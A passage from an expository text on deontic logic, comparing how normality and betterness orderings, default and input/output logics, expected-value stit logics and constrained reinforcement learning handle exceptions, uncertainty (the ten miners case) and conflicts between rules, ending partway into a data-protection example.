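The normality ordering uses a method by Daniel Lehmann. Parent's example has two normality rules: you normally do not eat asparagus, and at a restaurant you normally do. The method first sorts the rules by specificity, reading them all as material conditionals. If together they imply that a rule's condition is false, that rule moves up a level. The procedure is then repeated with the rules that moved up. In the example, the two conditionals imply that you are not at a restaurant, so the restaurant rule moves up. Of two worlds, the one that breaks fewer rules at the top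 level is more normal, and lower levels matter only when there is a tie. It is therefore most normal to be somewhere other than a restaurant and not eat asparagus. Eating asparagus, at a restaurant or elsewhere, comes next, and being at a restaurant without eating it is least normal.

The ideality ordering follows Delgrande's method, with the stricter definition of overriding. A world's violation set contains every obligation broken in that world, except those suspended by an overriding obligation whose condition is true there. One world is at least as good as another if its violation set is a subset of the other's.

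The methods differ because exceptions affect normality and ideality differently. A penguin that cannot fly conforms to the rule about penguins but is still an unusual bird, whereas a guest who eats asparagus with their fingers is not at fault at all.

The test for O(B/A) compares the most normal worlds where A and B are both true with the most normal worlds where A is true and B is false. O(B/A) holds if the first group contains a world such that no world in the second group is at least as good. Without normality rules, all worlds are equally normal, and the test is the same as the rule of Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis whenever A is possible.

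A statement follows from the lists if it is true in every model that fits the known facts and takes its two orderings from the lists. Adding a rule changes the orderings, so a statement that followed before may no longer follow.

The table covers dinners away from restaurants with your napkin on your lap. Without the napkin, each violation set also contains the napkin rule.

| World | Normality | Violation set |
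|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, cutlery | most normal | empty |
| No asparagus, fingers | most normal | fingers rule |
| Asparagus, fingers | less normal | empty |
| Asparagus, cutlery | less normal | asparagus rule |

The results are the ones Horty asked for:

- O(not-f) holds. The most normal worlds where you use your fingers have no asparagus, so they all break the fingers rule, while some equally normal worlds with cutlery break nothing.
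- O(f/a) holds and O(not-f/a) does not, because with asparagus only fingers can leave the violation set empty.
- O(n/a) holds, because leaving the napkin off always breaks a rule.
- O(not-a) does not hold. Asparagus eaten with fingers breaks nothing, so no world without asparagus is better.

Given these results, the system is not closed under consequence. "You do not eat with your fingers" implies "you do not eat asparagus with your fingers", but only the first is obligatory. This failure is welcome, since the second would forbid what the asparagus rule requires. A more awkward failure is that, by the same truth condition, you ought to *neither have asparagus nor eat with your fingers*, yet avoiding asparagus is not a duty by itself. The compound duty holds because the most normal worlds where it is violated are dinners without asparagus where you use your fingers, and these all break the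 fingers rule. A program that splits compound duties into their parts will therefore derive a duty to avoid asparagus, which prohibits the exception again.

Normality can also turn an exception into the default. If a restaurant serves asparagus in all the most normal worlds, you ought to eat with your fingers before you know what the waiter is bringing. If the waiter brings something else, you ought to use cutlery.

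### When strengthening and the general rule survive

Parent proves that a listed obligation O(B/A) can be strengthened to O(B/A and C) if no listed obligation overrides it and A, B and C can all be true together. The proof starts with a most normal world where all three are true. The obligation is not in that world's violation set, but it is in the violation set of every world where A and C are true and B is false, since nothing can suspend it. So none of those worlds is at least as good as the first one.

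The napkin rule meets these conditions. The fingers rule does not, because the asparagus rule overrides it. For obligations of this kind, a separate theorem guarantees that O(B/A) itself does not drown if:

- for every obligation that overrides it, the list of normality rules says that its condition is normally false;
- A and B can be true together;
- in at least one of the most normal worlds, someone breaks the obligation.

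So the writer must declare every exception abnormal. That declaration would be false in a canteen that serves asparagus every other day, but without it the fingers rule drowns, as it does in Delgrande's system.

The last condition matters when people behave well. Suppose we add the normality rule that people who eat with their fingers are normally eating asparagus, as we would expect of guests with good manners. The most normal worlds where you use your fingers now contain asparagus. Some of these worlds violate no rule, so the fingers rule drowns. Parent treats normal compliance as a separate issue, but a rule that vanishes because people normally follow it can't be used to check compliance.

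Keeping the general rule also has a practical risk. If the first-aid agent's list says that people are normally conscious, the agent has a duty to give water to anyone overheated, even if it has not checked whether they are conscious. Delgrande's ranking is safer in this case.

Both systems give an unwanted result when two exceptions overlap. Suppose we add the rule that you must not use your fingers at a formal dinner. Neither this rule nor the asparagus rule is more specific, so neither overrides the other. At a formal dinner with asparagus, you break one of them whatever you do. Every such dinner is therefore worse than a dinner without asparagus, so both systems make it obligatory not to have asparagus at formal dinners.

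Ranking the rules by importance does not remove this prohibition. Delgrande describes doing this with numerical weights, which let several minor breaches outweigh a serious one, and with strict ranks, under which no number of breaches of etiquette can outweigh a killing. Either method would settle whether to use your fingers at the formal dinner, but you would still break a rule, so the dinner would still be worse than one without asparagus. If the writer instead adds a more specific rule, "at a formal dinner with asparagus, use cutlery", it overrides the asparagus rule, and you can then eat the asparagus without breaking any rule.

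### The example as a permission list

In the permission-list system, Ciabattoni and colleagues include the rules "you do not eat with your fingers" and "if there is asparagus, you eat with your fingers". They assume that you can avoid using your fingers and that you can eat asparagus with them. The system then correctly derives that using your fingers is defeasibly prohibited in general and defeasibly obligatory when there is asparagus.

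They also conclude that asparagus is not prohibited, on the grounds that permission to have it is derivable. However, their own model of the example is a counterexample. It has one world where you eat asparagus with your fingers and another where you neither have asparagus nor eat with your fingers. The second world satisfies both entries and the first satisfies only one, so the only best world has no asparagus.

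Their conclusion still follows, but for a different reason. A defeasible prohibition of asparagus also requires a derivable permission to go without it, and their premises leave open whether going without it is possible. Once we add the obvious premise that you can have a meal with neither asparagus nor fingers, asparagus is defeasibly prohibited because both entries can be true together only without it. Green lights were defeasibly prohibited for the robot for the same reason.

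Listing "there is asparagus" as well, the same repair that worked for the storeroom, makes asparagus permitted but defeats the fingers rule. The new entry and the conditional one together require fingers, so permission to use your fingers can now be derived without any condition.

| System | Fingers, given asparagus | Fingers, in general | Asparagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion, with no rule suspended | optional | forbidden | forbidden |
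| Delgrande | obligatory | not forbidden | not forbidden |
| Parent | obligatory | forbidden | not forbidden |
| Permission list, if you can avoid both | obligatory | forbidden | forbidden |
| The same list with "there is asparagus" added | obligatory | not forbidden | not forbidden |

### Deriving duties from the rules themselves

Other logicians use norm-based systems instead of a ranking. These systems treat a rule as an instruction for drawing conclusions, not as a sentence that is true or false in a world. One finds the rules that apply to the facts and collects what they require.

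Horty builds on default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* explains that a default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. If you can prove the prerequisite and cannot refute the justifications, you may draw the conclusion. Applying as many rules as possible yields an *extension*, a set of sentences that describes what you ought to do. Under the rules of etiquette, you ought to use cutlery and the napkin when there is no asparagus. If there is asparagus, the rule about it overrides the rule against eating with your fingers, so you ought to use your fingers and the napkin. The rules don't determine whether you ought to have asparagus, because none of them has a conclusion about that.

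When neither of two conflicting rules overrides the other, there can be several extensions. At the formal dinner with asparagus, one extension contains eating with fingers and another eating with cutlery. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* distinguishes two ways of deriving duties from defaults, roughly a credulous and a skeptical one. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one extension, and so has two incompatible duties here. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, such as the napkin. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses the credulous approach because skepticism would exclude too many viable duties. It also allows rules with an "unless" clause, such as "a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is night".

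Horty's approach requires a special logic for obligations. *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* (1997) instead recommends adding the usual deontic principles to an existing default logic.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair (A, B), read "if A, then B is obligatory". The input is what is known about the situation, and the output is what the norms require in it. The basic version allows unrestricted strengthening, so it cannot handle exceptions. The constrained version removes norms when too many apply:

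1. Find the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with a given constraint, such as the input itself.
2. Compute the output of each set.
3. Keep what all the outputs have in common.

If there is a fence, for example, the ban on fences is inconsistent with the input and is removed, leaving the duty to have a white fence.

Parent proves that part of the two-ordering system corresponds exactly to constrained input/output logic. The translation adds a clause to each norm's condition saying that no overriding norm applies, much as the library rule was reworded by hand. The fingers rule becomes "if there is no asparagus, do not eat with your fingers". The result assumes that there are no normality rules, that every logically consistent description is true in some world, and that obligation follows Bengt Hansson's rule with maximal worlds. Under these assumptions, O(B/A) follows from the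 original list exactly when B is in the final output of the translated norms for input A.

The two sides are linked because a world's violation set contains a norm exactly when the translated norm, read as a material conditional, is false at that world. So the best A-worlds are those that satisfy one of the largest sets of translated norms consistent with A. Delgrande had already proved a similar equivalence using sets of conditionals instead of input/output logic. For the rule of Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis, Parent proves only one direction, namely that everything in the output is obligatory if the condition is possible.

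The theorem concerns an unusually strong version of input/output logic, in which the input is part of the output and norms work like material conditionals. This version shares some of the weaknesses of rankings. With no information as input, the etiquette norms yield the napkin rule and "you eat with your fingers exactly if there is asparagus", but not the fingers rule. Adding the rule about formal dinners also yields "no asparagus at formal dinners", which Horty's default rules do not imply. The translation has no counterpart to the normality ordering, which keeps the fingers rule from drowning.

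## Agents that must choose without knowing the outcome

In most of the examples so far, the agent can tell which world its choice will bring about. But an agent often cannot tell, because the outcome also depends on facts it does not know. A ranking of worlds is then not enough to determine what the agent ought to do.

### Ten miners

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, and blocking the other drowns them all. If both shafts stay open, one miner drowns, whichever shaft they are in. The table gives the number of survivors.

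| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that we ought to block neither shaft. Best-world semantics gives the opposite result. If we rank the six worlds by the number of survivors, the two best are those in which we block the shaft the miners are in. Blocking a shaft is therefore obligatory, and blocking neither is forbidden. Saving all ten miners is also obligatory, although nobody knows which shaft they are in.

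A different ranking would not help. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B, so in either case we ought to block a shaft. Even in Åqvist's weakest system, whatever is obligatory under each of two conditions is obligatory given that one or the other holds. We know the miners are in A or B, so we ought to block a shaft. We could avoid this conclusion by giving the highest rank to the worlds where both shafts are open, but then we ought to leave both open even when we know where the miners are.

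*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) lists the few principles of preference logic that have survived criticism. One is that if you ought to do something given C and also given not-C, you ought to do it without checking whether C is true. This is reasonable for a single action. The law that causes the trouble resembles this principle but is applied to "block a shaft", which covers two actions, and the right one depends on where the miners are. The paper argues that an "ought" depends on how likely an action is to lead to each world, as well as on how desirable the worlds are.

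Closure under consequence may also be at fault. Given all the facts, either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, and in either case closure implies that we ought to block a shaft. *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), a blog post on this argument, rejects closure because blocking a shaft might mean blocking the wrong one, and nobody ought to do what would make things worse. But giving up closure only removes a bad conclusion, without establishing that we ought to leave both shafts open.

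### A ranking that depends on information

Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that any ranking of worlds must depend on what we know. Given what we know now, the worlds with both shafts open are ideal. If we learn that the miners are in A, those worlds are no longer ideal. On this account, we evaluate an "if" sentence by temporarily adding its condition to our information. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true because blocking A is best given the added information.

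Factual detachment therefore fails. Even if the miners are in A, it does not follow that we ought to block A. The inference is safe once we know they are there.

Many philosophers would instead distinguish an objective "ought", based on all the facts, from a subjective one, based on what the agent knows. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this distinction can't explain advice. Someone who has seen the miners may tell us, "No, you ought to block A", and seems to be disagreeing with us, not using "ought" in a different sense. An adviser who knows more than we do about the water, but not where the miners are, would need a third sense.

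Kolodny and MacFarlane's semantics leaves open how information determines the ranking. The order of the outcomes and their probabilities are not enough to determine it. Suppose that leaving both shafts open saved only four miners. Ten survivors would still be better than four, and four better than none, but blocking either shaft would now save more people on average. They quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who says that what you ought to do subjectively also depends on *how much* better one outcome is than another. You shouldn't speed through a blind intersection even if there is very probably no car coming, but you might if the only danger were a mud puddle with the same probability.

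### Ordering actions by dominance

John Horty's logic of "seeing to it that" ranks actions without using probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, summarize it. A *history* is a complete course of events, and each history has a value. An action is represented by the set of histories that remain possible once the agent performs it. A *state* is a combination of choices that other agents make at the same time. Then:

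- One action is at least as good as another if, in every state, every history that the first allows is at least as good as every history that the second allows.
- An action is permitted if no available action is strictly better.
- The agent ought to see to it that A if every permitted action guarantees A.

Horty calls the permitted actions "optimal", although they are only maximal.

The miners' location is a settled fact, not another agent's choice, so the definition, applied directly, requires us to block whichever shaft they are in. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, call this the objective "ought" and add a subjective one. To define the subjective one, they compare actions in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

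On the subjective version, blocking A is better than blocking neither shaft if the miners are in A and worse if they are in B, so the two actions are incomparable. The other pairs are also incomparable, so all three actions are permitted. Dominance therefore no longer forbids leaving both shafts open, but it also permits blocking one shaft at the risk of killing all ten miners.

Ranking actions by dominance can still exclude some mistakes. If a fourth action saved eight miners wherever they were, it would be forbidden, because blocking neither shaft always saves nine. But if blocking neither had even a tiny chance of saving only seven, it would no longer dominate the fourth action, and both would be permitted.

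### Ordering actions by expected value

The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action is permitted if no available action has a higher expected value. The agent ought to see to it that A if every permitted action guarantees A. In the miners case, blocking neither shaft has an expected value of 9 and the other two actions each have 5, so only blocking neither is permitted.

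| Action | Best worlds | Dominance (subjective) | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Block B | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Block neither | forbidden | permitted | obligatory |

Blocking neither shaft is obligatory when the probability that the miners are in A is between 10% and 90%. At exactly 90%, blocking A is equally good, and above 90%, blocking A is obligatory. Sven Ove Hansson's maximin ranking also puts blocking neither first, because its worst case is nine survivors. But maximin ignores probabilities, so it would put blocking neither first even if we were 99% sure that the miners were in A. Hansson's objection to probability weights concerned the agent's own future choices, so it does not apply to facts outside the agent's control.

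With this ordering, which laws hold depends on the kind of condition added. If a condition only limits which actions are available, the ranking of the remaining actions stays the same. That ranking is transitive and total, so all the laws of Åqvist's strongest system, G, hold. If the condition is a fact about the world, it changes the probabilities and can reverse the ranking. Even a law of the weakest system can then fail, as it does in the miners case.

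Ramírez Abarca and Broersen compare the different "oughts" in an example based on the film *The Verdict*. An anesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly otherwise. The patient has eaten, but the chart is wrong, so the anesthesiologist thinks the stomach is probably empty. Objectively, she ought to withhold the anesthetic. By subjective dominance, she may give it or withhold it. By expected value, she ought to give it, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think this helps to excuse her when the patient dies.

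The last result depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign 1 to a patient who is ready for surgery, 0 to withholding the anesthetic and −1 to death. With these values, she ought to give the anesthetic whenever she thinks the patient's stomach is more likely to be empty than full. If death counted as −100, she would have to be more than 99% sure that it was empty.

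If the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely each situation is, and every situation has a nonzero probability, an action with the highest expected value is never dominated. Whatever is obligatory by dominance is then also obligatory by expected value. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's definition doesn't guarantee this, because it allows the agent's action to count as evidence about the situation. In a variation of their example, giving the anesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the stomach is empty, and both are worth 0 if it is full, so giving it dominates. But if the probability of an empty stomach is 10% given that the agent gives the anesthetic and 90% given that the agent withholds it, giving it has an expected value of only 0.2, against 0.9 for withholding it. A designer who doesn't want this result has to use the same probabilities for every action.

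### Deontic Action Model Logic

In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) builds expected value into the Deontic Action Model Logic, a logic of knowledge and action. A model contains the worlds that each agent considers possible and gives each world a natural number for its desirability. A *decision point* is a set of at least two actions available to one agent. Each action has a precondition, which here describes its possible outcomes. To simulate an action, one keeps only the worlds that satisfy its precondition and averages their desirability.

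The new operator, written here as O(a|C), means "the agent ought to perform a under the condition C". It is true if:

- the agent can perform a;
- C is true after the agent performs a;
- no other action at the decision point has a higher average.

The miners model has six worlds, one for each combination of the miners' location (A or B) and the number of survivors (10, 9 or 0). Blocking A leaves two worlds, one where the miners are in A and ten survive and one where they are in B and none survive, so the average is 5. Blocking B also averages 5. Blocking neither leaves the two worlds with nine survivors, which average 9, so the agent ought to block neither. Cignarale gives every world equal weight and plans to add probabilities later. For now, one can represent a 90% chance by including nine copies of one world for each copy of the other.

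Unlike the condition in O(B/A), the condition C does not affect the averages. Under the condition that the miners are in A, blocking A still averages 5, so it is not obligatory. To derive the right duty, one has to model the agent learning where the miners are.

Cignarale gives a hospital example in which Alice must choose between two drugs. The first almost always works, except in patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice does not know that her patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an average value of 50 and she ought to give it. If her colleague Bethany tells her about the allergy, that average falls to 0 and Alice ought to give the second drug. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to tell Alice, on the condition that Alice then knows about the allergy and ought to give the second drug.

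Without that condition, Bethany also ought to stay silent. She already knows about the allergy, and Alice has not yet chosen a drug, so speaking and staying silent both average 20 from Bethany's point of view. This logic makes every action with the highest average obligatory, so a tie creates conflicting duties, whereas best-world semantics would let the agent choose between the tied actions. Cignarale leaves permission to future work. The obvious definition would permit every action with the highest average and make an action obligatory only if no other action ties with it.

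Cignarale's main formal result is a completeness theorem, which means that every formula true in all models is provable from the axioms. The proof works by translating each formula with the new operator into an older logic of actions and knowledge, which is known to be complete. But the proof has two gaps.

The first problem is in the axiom for negation, under which O(a|not-C) holds exactly when the agent can perform a and O(a|C) is false. The axiom omits the requirement that a have the highest average. Together with the other axioms, this omission makes every action the agent can perform, including blocking A, obligatory under a trivially true condition. Adding the requirement solves the problem.

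The second gap is harder to close. The proof treats "this action has the highest average" as a basic sentence with no internal structure. Two actions with the same precondition always have the same average, so if one is obligatory under a trivial condition, so is the other. This implication is true in all models, but it cannot be derived even from the corrected axioms. The axioms therefore describe how the operator interacts with knowledge and action, but the averages have to be compared by calculating them in a particular model.

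### Obligations for a learning agent

The miners case involves one decision, but a robot makes many in a row. Engineers often model a series of decisions as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. A *policy* selects an action for every state. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

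Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adapted Horty's logic to this setting by replacing dominance with expected value. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) distinguishes what an agent ought to do now from what it ought to do if it will always follow its best policy. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses the logic to change an agent's policy.

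Makarova and Abbas write the content of an obligation as a condition on probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot reaches the goal without entering a hazard first". In the underlying logic, an agent has this obligation if its best policy makes the condition true. The best policy is judged by an implicit reward for behaving properly, which is separate from the reward for completing the mission. Makarova and Abbas take the obligation as given, without constructing the implicit reward, and look for the policy that earns the most mission reward while satisfying the obligation.

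So in practice the designer writes the obligation directly, without needing to derive it from a betterness ordering. Makarova and Abbas discuss this, and suspect that for some obligations no reward for individual states would produce the right behavior. The designer would then have to assign values to whole histories, and choosing those values would require stating in logic the rule that they were supposed to explain.

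Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find any policy that satisfies the obligation.
2. For each state, calculate the probability of satisfying the condition from there under the current policy.
3. For each action available in that state, calculate what this probability would be if the agent took that action and then returned to the current policy.
4. Discard actions for which it is below the threshold, unless the condition can no longer be satisfied from that state.
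5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if it improves on the current one.
6. Repeat until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas present a theorem that this process ends with a policy that satisfies the obligation and cannot be improved by a change in a single state without violating it. The proof assumes that step 4 preserves the obligation, but it does not always do so. Suppose a robot must reach a patient with probability at least 0.5. Half the time the elevator breaks down and the robot never gets to the ward. On the ward, a slow route always leads to the patient, so the overall probability is 0.5. A faster route earns more reward but succeeds 60% of the time. The algorithm switches to it because 0.6 is above the threshold, and the overall probability falls to 0.3. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to recalculate the probability from the starting state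 before each switch.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two processes, with four and six states, small enough that they could find the best policy by checking every policy. In the smaller one, the algorithm found the best policy for both obligations they tried. In the larger one, which models a robot on a grid, it got stuck on a policy that satisfied an obligation to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.3 but had an expected reward of 26.03, when 78.71 was possible.

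Choosing some actions at random can help the algorithm escape such dead ends. For the obligation to avoid the hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting. The tests show that the method can work, but they show little about how it would perform on processes too large for an exhaustive search.

### What is lost when the ordering is a number

Two numbers are always comparable, so a rule-maker who assigns values must rank mailing a letter a week late against opening it, even with no view on which is worse. Giving both the same value would treat them as equally good rather than incomparable.

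Horty's models also assign a number to each history, but dominance depends only on the order of the numbers, so one could replace them with a ranking that leaves some histories incomparable. Calculating expected value requires the numbers themselves. A rule-maker could use separate scales for punctuality and privacy, and count an action as better only if its expected value is at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. This would keep some actions incomparable, but it would also leave more choices undecided.

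Numerical values also make it hard to express a rule that no gain may outweigh. Suppose that harming a bystander counts as −1,000. A one in a thousand chance of harm then lowers an action's expected value by only one point, which a slightly faster delivery could make up for. A larger penalty only raises the gain needed to outweigh the risk. An infinite penalty makes every action with any risk of harm equally bad, and almost every action has some risk. One could instead rank actions first by the probability of harm and use other values only to break ties, but then a difference of one in a billion in that probability would override everything else.

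Makarova and Abbas avoid this by keeping the obligation separate from the reward. Their example is a home care robot whose mission is to help with medication, showers and breakfast as quickly as possible. On most days breakfast should come after the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. They argue that a single reward that balances all this is very difficult to design. With a separate obligation, no amount of time saved can justify a policy that falls below the required probability.

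A drawback of the threshold is that only the reward matters above it, so a policy that avoids the hazard 86% of the time is preferable to one that avoids it 99% of the time if the first earns slightly more. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers can often derive thresholds from component failure rates and from what is acceptable in a particular use.

An obligation of this kind also applies to the policy, not to individual outcomes. A robot that enters the hazard has not violated its obligation if its policy avoids the hazard often enough. If every entry should count as a violation, the designer has to add a separate rule against entering the hazard.

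## Checking a rule set for conflicts by machine

Each rule a designer adds may conflict with existing ones. These conflicts are easy to overlook in a long list, so it makes sense to have a computer look for them, but someone must first define what a conflict is. Logicians usually call a set of formulas consistent if at least one model makes all of them true. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) uses this definition and points out that the result depends on the logic. For example, "p is obligatory" and "not-p is obligatory" are consistent in a logic that tolerates conflicting duties, but not in SDL.

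### Two rules for a valve

Suppose a plant's rules include "open the valve" and "close the valve", and a valve is closed whenever it is not open. Let V be "the valve is open".

If we write the rules as OV and O(not-V), they cannot both hold in best-world semantics when there is a best world, because the valve would have to be both open and closed there. Åqvist's F and the stronger systems guarantee a best world, so the two formulas have no model in them. In E, the formulas have models without a best world, where everything is obligatory. Under the maximal reading, three worlds in a cycle of strict betterness form such a model. Under the optimal reading, one world is enough if it is not at least as good as itself, which E allows.

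A program that works in E will therefore report that the two rules are consistent. The user then has to check whether the rules make a contradiction obligatory. If they do, there are no best worlds, and the reported consistency does not show that the rules are free of conflict.

A program can also compute the ranking from the rules. Suppose one rule requires a valve to be open and another requires it to be closed. If the program compares worlds by inclusion, one world is at least as good as another when it satisfies every rule the other satisfies, so the open-valve and closed-valve worlds are incomparable. If the program counts the rules satisfied, the two worlds are equally good.

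| Use of the rules | Opening and closing the valve |
|---|---|
| Formulas in SDL, F or G | no model |
| Formulas in E | each is obligatory and forbidden, like everything else |
| Inclusion, maximal worlds | each is permitted |
| Inclusion, optimal worlds | each is obligatory and forbidden, like everything else |
| Inclusion, rule of Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis | each is obligatory and forbidden, but other acts are unaffected |
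| Counting, with any of these three truth conditions | each is permitted |
| Formulas in Sven Ove Hansson's system | each is obligatory and forbidden, because both rank at or below the cut-off |

With maximal worlds or with counting, the program treats two contradictory orders as a free choice and does not report a conflict. Checking whether a model exists does not reveal the conflict either, because every finite list yields a ranking with best worlds, even if its entries contradict each other, as Ciabattoni and colleagues prove for their permission lists. This is the right result for permissions, since a designer lists both acts in order to allow both, but in a list of duties it hides a conflict.

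### An alarm for computed rankings

A program can check for conflicts in a situation A by collecting the rules that an agent could obey in A if each were the only rule, then testing whether the agent can obey all of them together. If the agent can't, the rules conflict in A.

When a program ranks worlds by inclusion, one world is at least as good as another if it obeys every rule the other obeys. An optimal A-world is at least as good as every other A-world, so it obeys every rule that any A-world obeys. Conversely, an A-world that obeys all those rules is optimal. So the rules that can each be obeyed in A can all be obeyed together exactly if there is an optimal A-world. A program can therefore choose its acts by looking at the maximal worlds and treat the absence of an optimal world as a warning that the rules conflict.

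This test detects the conflict in the cottage rules that best-world semantics accepted: no dog, a warning sign if there is a dog, and no sign. It raises no alarm for cottages in general, because a cottage with neither a dog nor a sign satisfies all three rules. Given that there is a dog, the owner can obey either of the rules about signs but not both, so no world is optimal and the test raises an alarm.

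The test also gives false alarms. The rule against eating with your fingers conflicts with the rule to eat asparagus with your fingers when there is asparagus, although the second is an intended exception to the first. A program should therefore remove overridden rules before it runs the test. If worlds are ranked by counting, the test is useless because any two worlds are comparable and a finite list always leaves an optimal one.

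### Conflicts between conditional rules

A check of formulas can also miss a conflict between conditional rules. The rules "if the pressure is high, open the valve" and "if the pressure is high, close the valve" have a model even in G, one in which the pressure is never high. To expose the conflict, the rule-writer has to add the premise that high pressure is possible. The formulas then have no model in F or any stronger system.

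That premise is not enough if the conditions differ. Let H be "the pressure is high" and I be "there is ice in the pipe", and suppose the rules are O(V/H) and O(not-V/I). These rules are consistent in G even with the premise that H and I can occur together. Both hold, for example, in a ranking where the best worlds with high pressure have no ice and an open valve, and the best worlds with ice have normal pressure and a closed valve. The rules don't settle whether the valve should be open when there is both high pressure and ice.

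The conflict still affects what the rules imply. Together, the two rules make it obligatory, given high pressure (H) or ice (I), not to have both. If H and I were both true in one of the best worlds where at least one of them is true, that world would also be among the best H-worlds and the best I-worlds. The valve would then be both open and closed, which is impossible. The etiquette rules forbade asparagus in the same way. To test for the conflict, the rule-writer can add P(H and I/H or I), which means that there is nothing wrong with having both. With this premise, the rules have no model even in E, and the computer reports the conflict.

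### Five checks

Benzmüller and colleagues list three basic tasks for a program that reasons about norms: checking whether a situation or an intended act complies with the rules, whether a given obligation follows from them, and whether the rules are consistent. If the answer is no, the program should also explain why, for instance by finding a smallest set of conflicting rules. Model finders, which search for a model of given formulas, can establish consistency, show why something does not follow, and help explain why a situation or act does not comply. The other tasks generally require a theorem prover.

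For someone who writes rules, these tasks lead to five practical checks.

| Check | Question for the computer | Where it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Joint satisfiability | Do the rules have a model in which every condition is possible? | F and stronger systems; SDL if no rule concerns violations |
| Redundancy | Does one rule follow from the others? | Åqvist's systems |
| Unintended permissions | Is an act permitted that should not be? | Åqvist's systems, computed rankings, permission lists |
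| No permitted option | Is every available act forbidden in some situation? | Rule of Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis; Sven Ove Hansson's system |
| Duty lost to an exception | Does an old duty still hold after the new rule? | Systems of Delgrande and Parent, permission lists |

When a program computes the ranking from a list of rules, a rule is redundant only if deleting it leaves every comparison the same. A rule that follows logically from the others may not meet this condition. Suppose the only rule is "the valve is open and the alarm is on". Adding "the valve is open", which follows from it, changes the ranking, because a world with an open valve and a silent alarm now obeys one rule and ranks above any world with a closed valve. Under inclusion, one can check whether a rule is redundant by looking for two worlds u and w such that w obeys every other rule that u obeys, and u obeys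 the rule in question but w does not. If there are none, the rule-writer can delete the rule.

To find unintended permissions in a set of formulas, the user has to check both whether the formulas imply that an act is permitted and whether they imply that it is forbidden. Often they imply neither, because different rankings satisfy the same rules. For example, the mayor's original rules about dogs and fences do not settle whether someone who has either a dog or a fence, but not both, may have the dog. A computed ranking gives an answer, but that answer may come from the method used to compute the ranking rather than from anything the mayor decided.

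In F, checking for situations with no permitted option is uninformative. Every possible situation has a best world, and the agent does something in that world, so at least one option is permitted. Rules that forbid every option have no model. In Sven Ove Hansson's system, the corresponding question is whether the obligations are obeyable, meaning that at least one complete option contains nothing wrong. An agent using a permission list can get stuck because the premises do not determine which option is permitted, as the robot did at the red light.

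In Åqvist's systems, adding a premise never removes a duty, so the last check always succeeds. The user should instead check whether the rules now forbid the situation in which the exception applies.

### System E in a proof assistant

Writing a new theorem prover for each deontic logic would take a lot of work. Benzmüller and colleagues avoid this by translating the logics into higher-order logic, which already has good provers. Higher-order logic can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual things. In the translation, a deontic formula becomes a property of worlds. For the logic E, O(B/A) becomes the statement that every A-world that is at least as good as all the A-worlds is a B-world. The translation assumes nothing about the betterness relation until the user adds a property such as transitivity.

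The translation takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. A theorem shows that a formula is valid in E exactly if its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Isabelle comes with Sledgehammer, which passes a problem to several automatic provers, and Nitpick, which looks for a model or a counterexample. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so a search may end without an answer, though this is often not a problem in practice.

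Parent and Benzmüller later put the maximal rule, the optimal rule and Lewis's rule in a single file so that users can compare them on the same example. Isabelle verified the file in 1 minute and 50 seconds on an Apple M1 computer with 8 GB of memory. Nitpick took 15 seconds of that time to find 40 models, and Sledgehammer took the remaining 1 minute and 35 seconds for its proofs. Nitpick describes every world in the models it finds, but Sledgehammer lists only the definitions and lemmas a proof needs, not its steps. A rule-writer will therefore usually learn more from a counterexample than from a successful proof.

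### Unlawfully processed data

LogiKEy, the method of Benzmüller and colleagues, organizes the work in three layers: the logic, the theory of the legal or ethical field, and the application. If a test at one layer gives a bad result, the user can revise the layers below, including the logic.

They illustrate this with European data-protection law and a contract:

1. Personal data must be processed lawfully.
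2. If data have been processed unlawfully, the company must erase them.
3. If data are processed lawfully, the company must keep them, as agreed with the customer.
4. Some data have been processed unlawfully.

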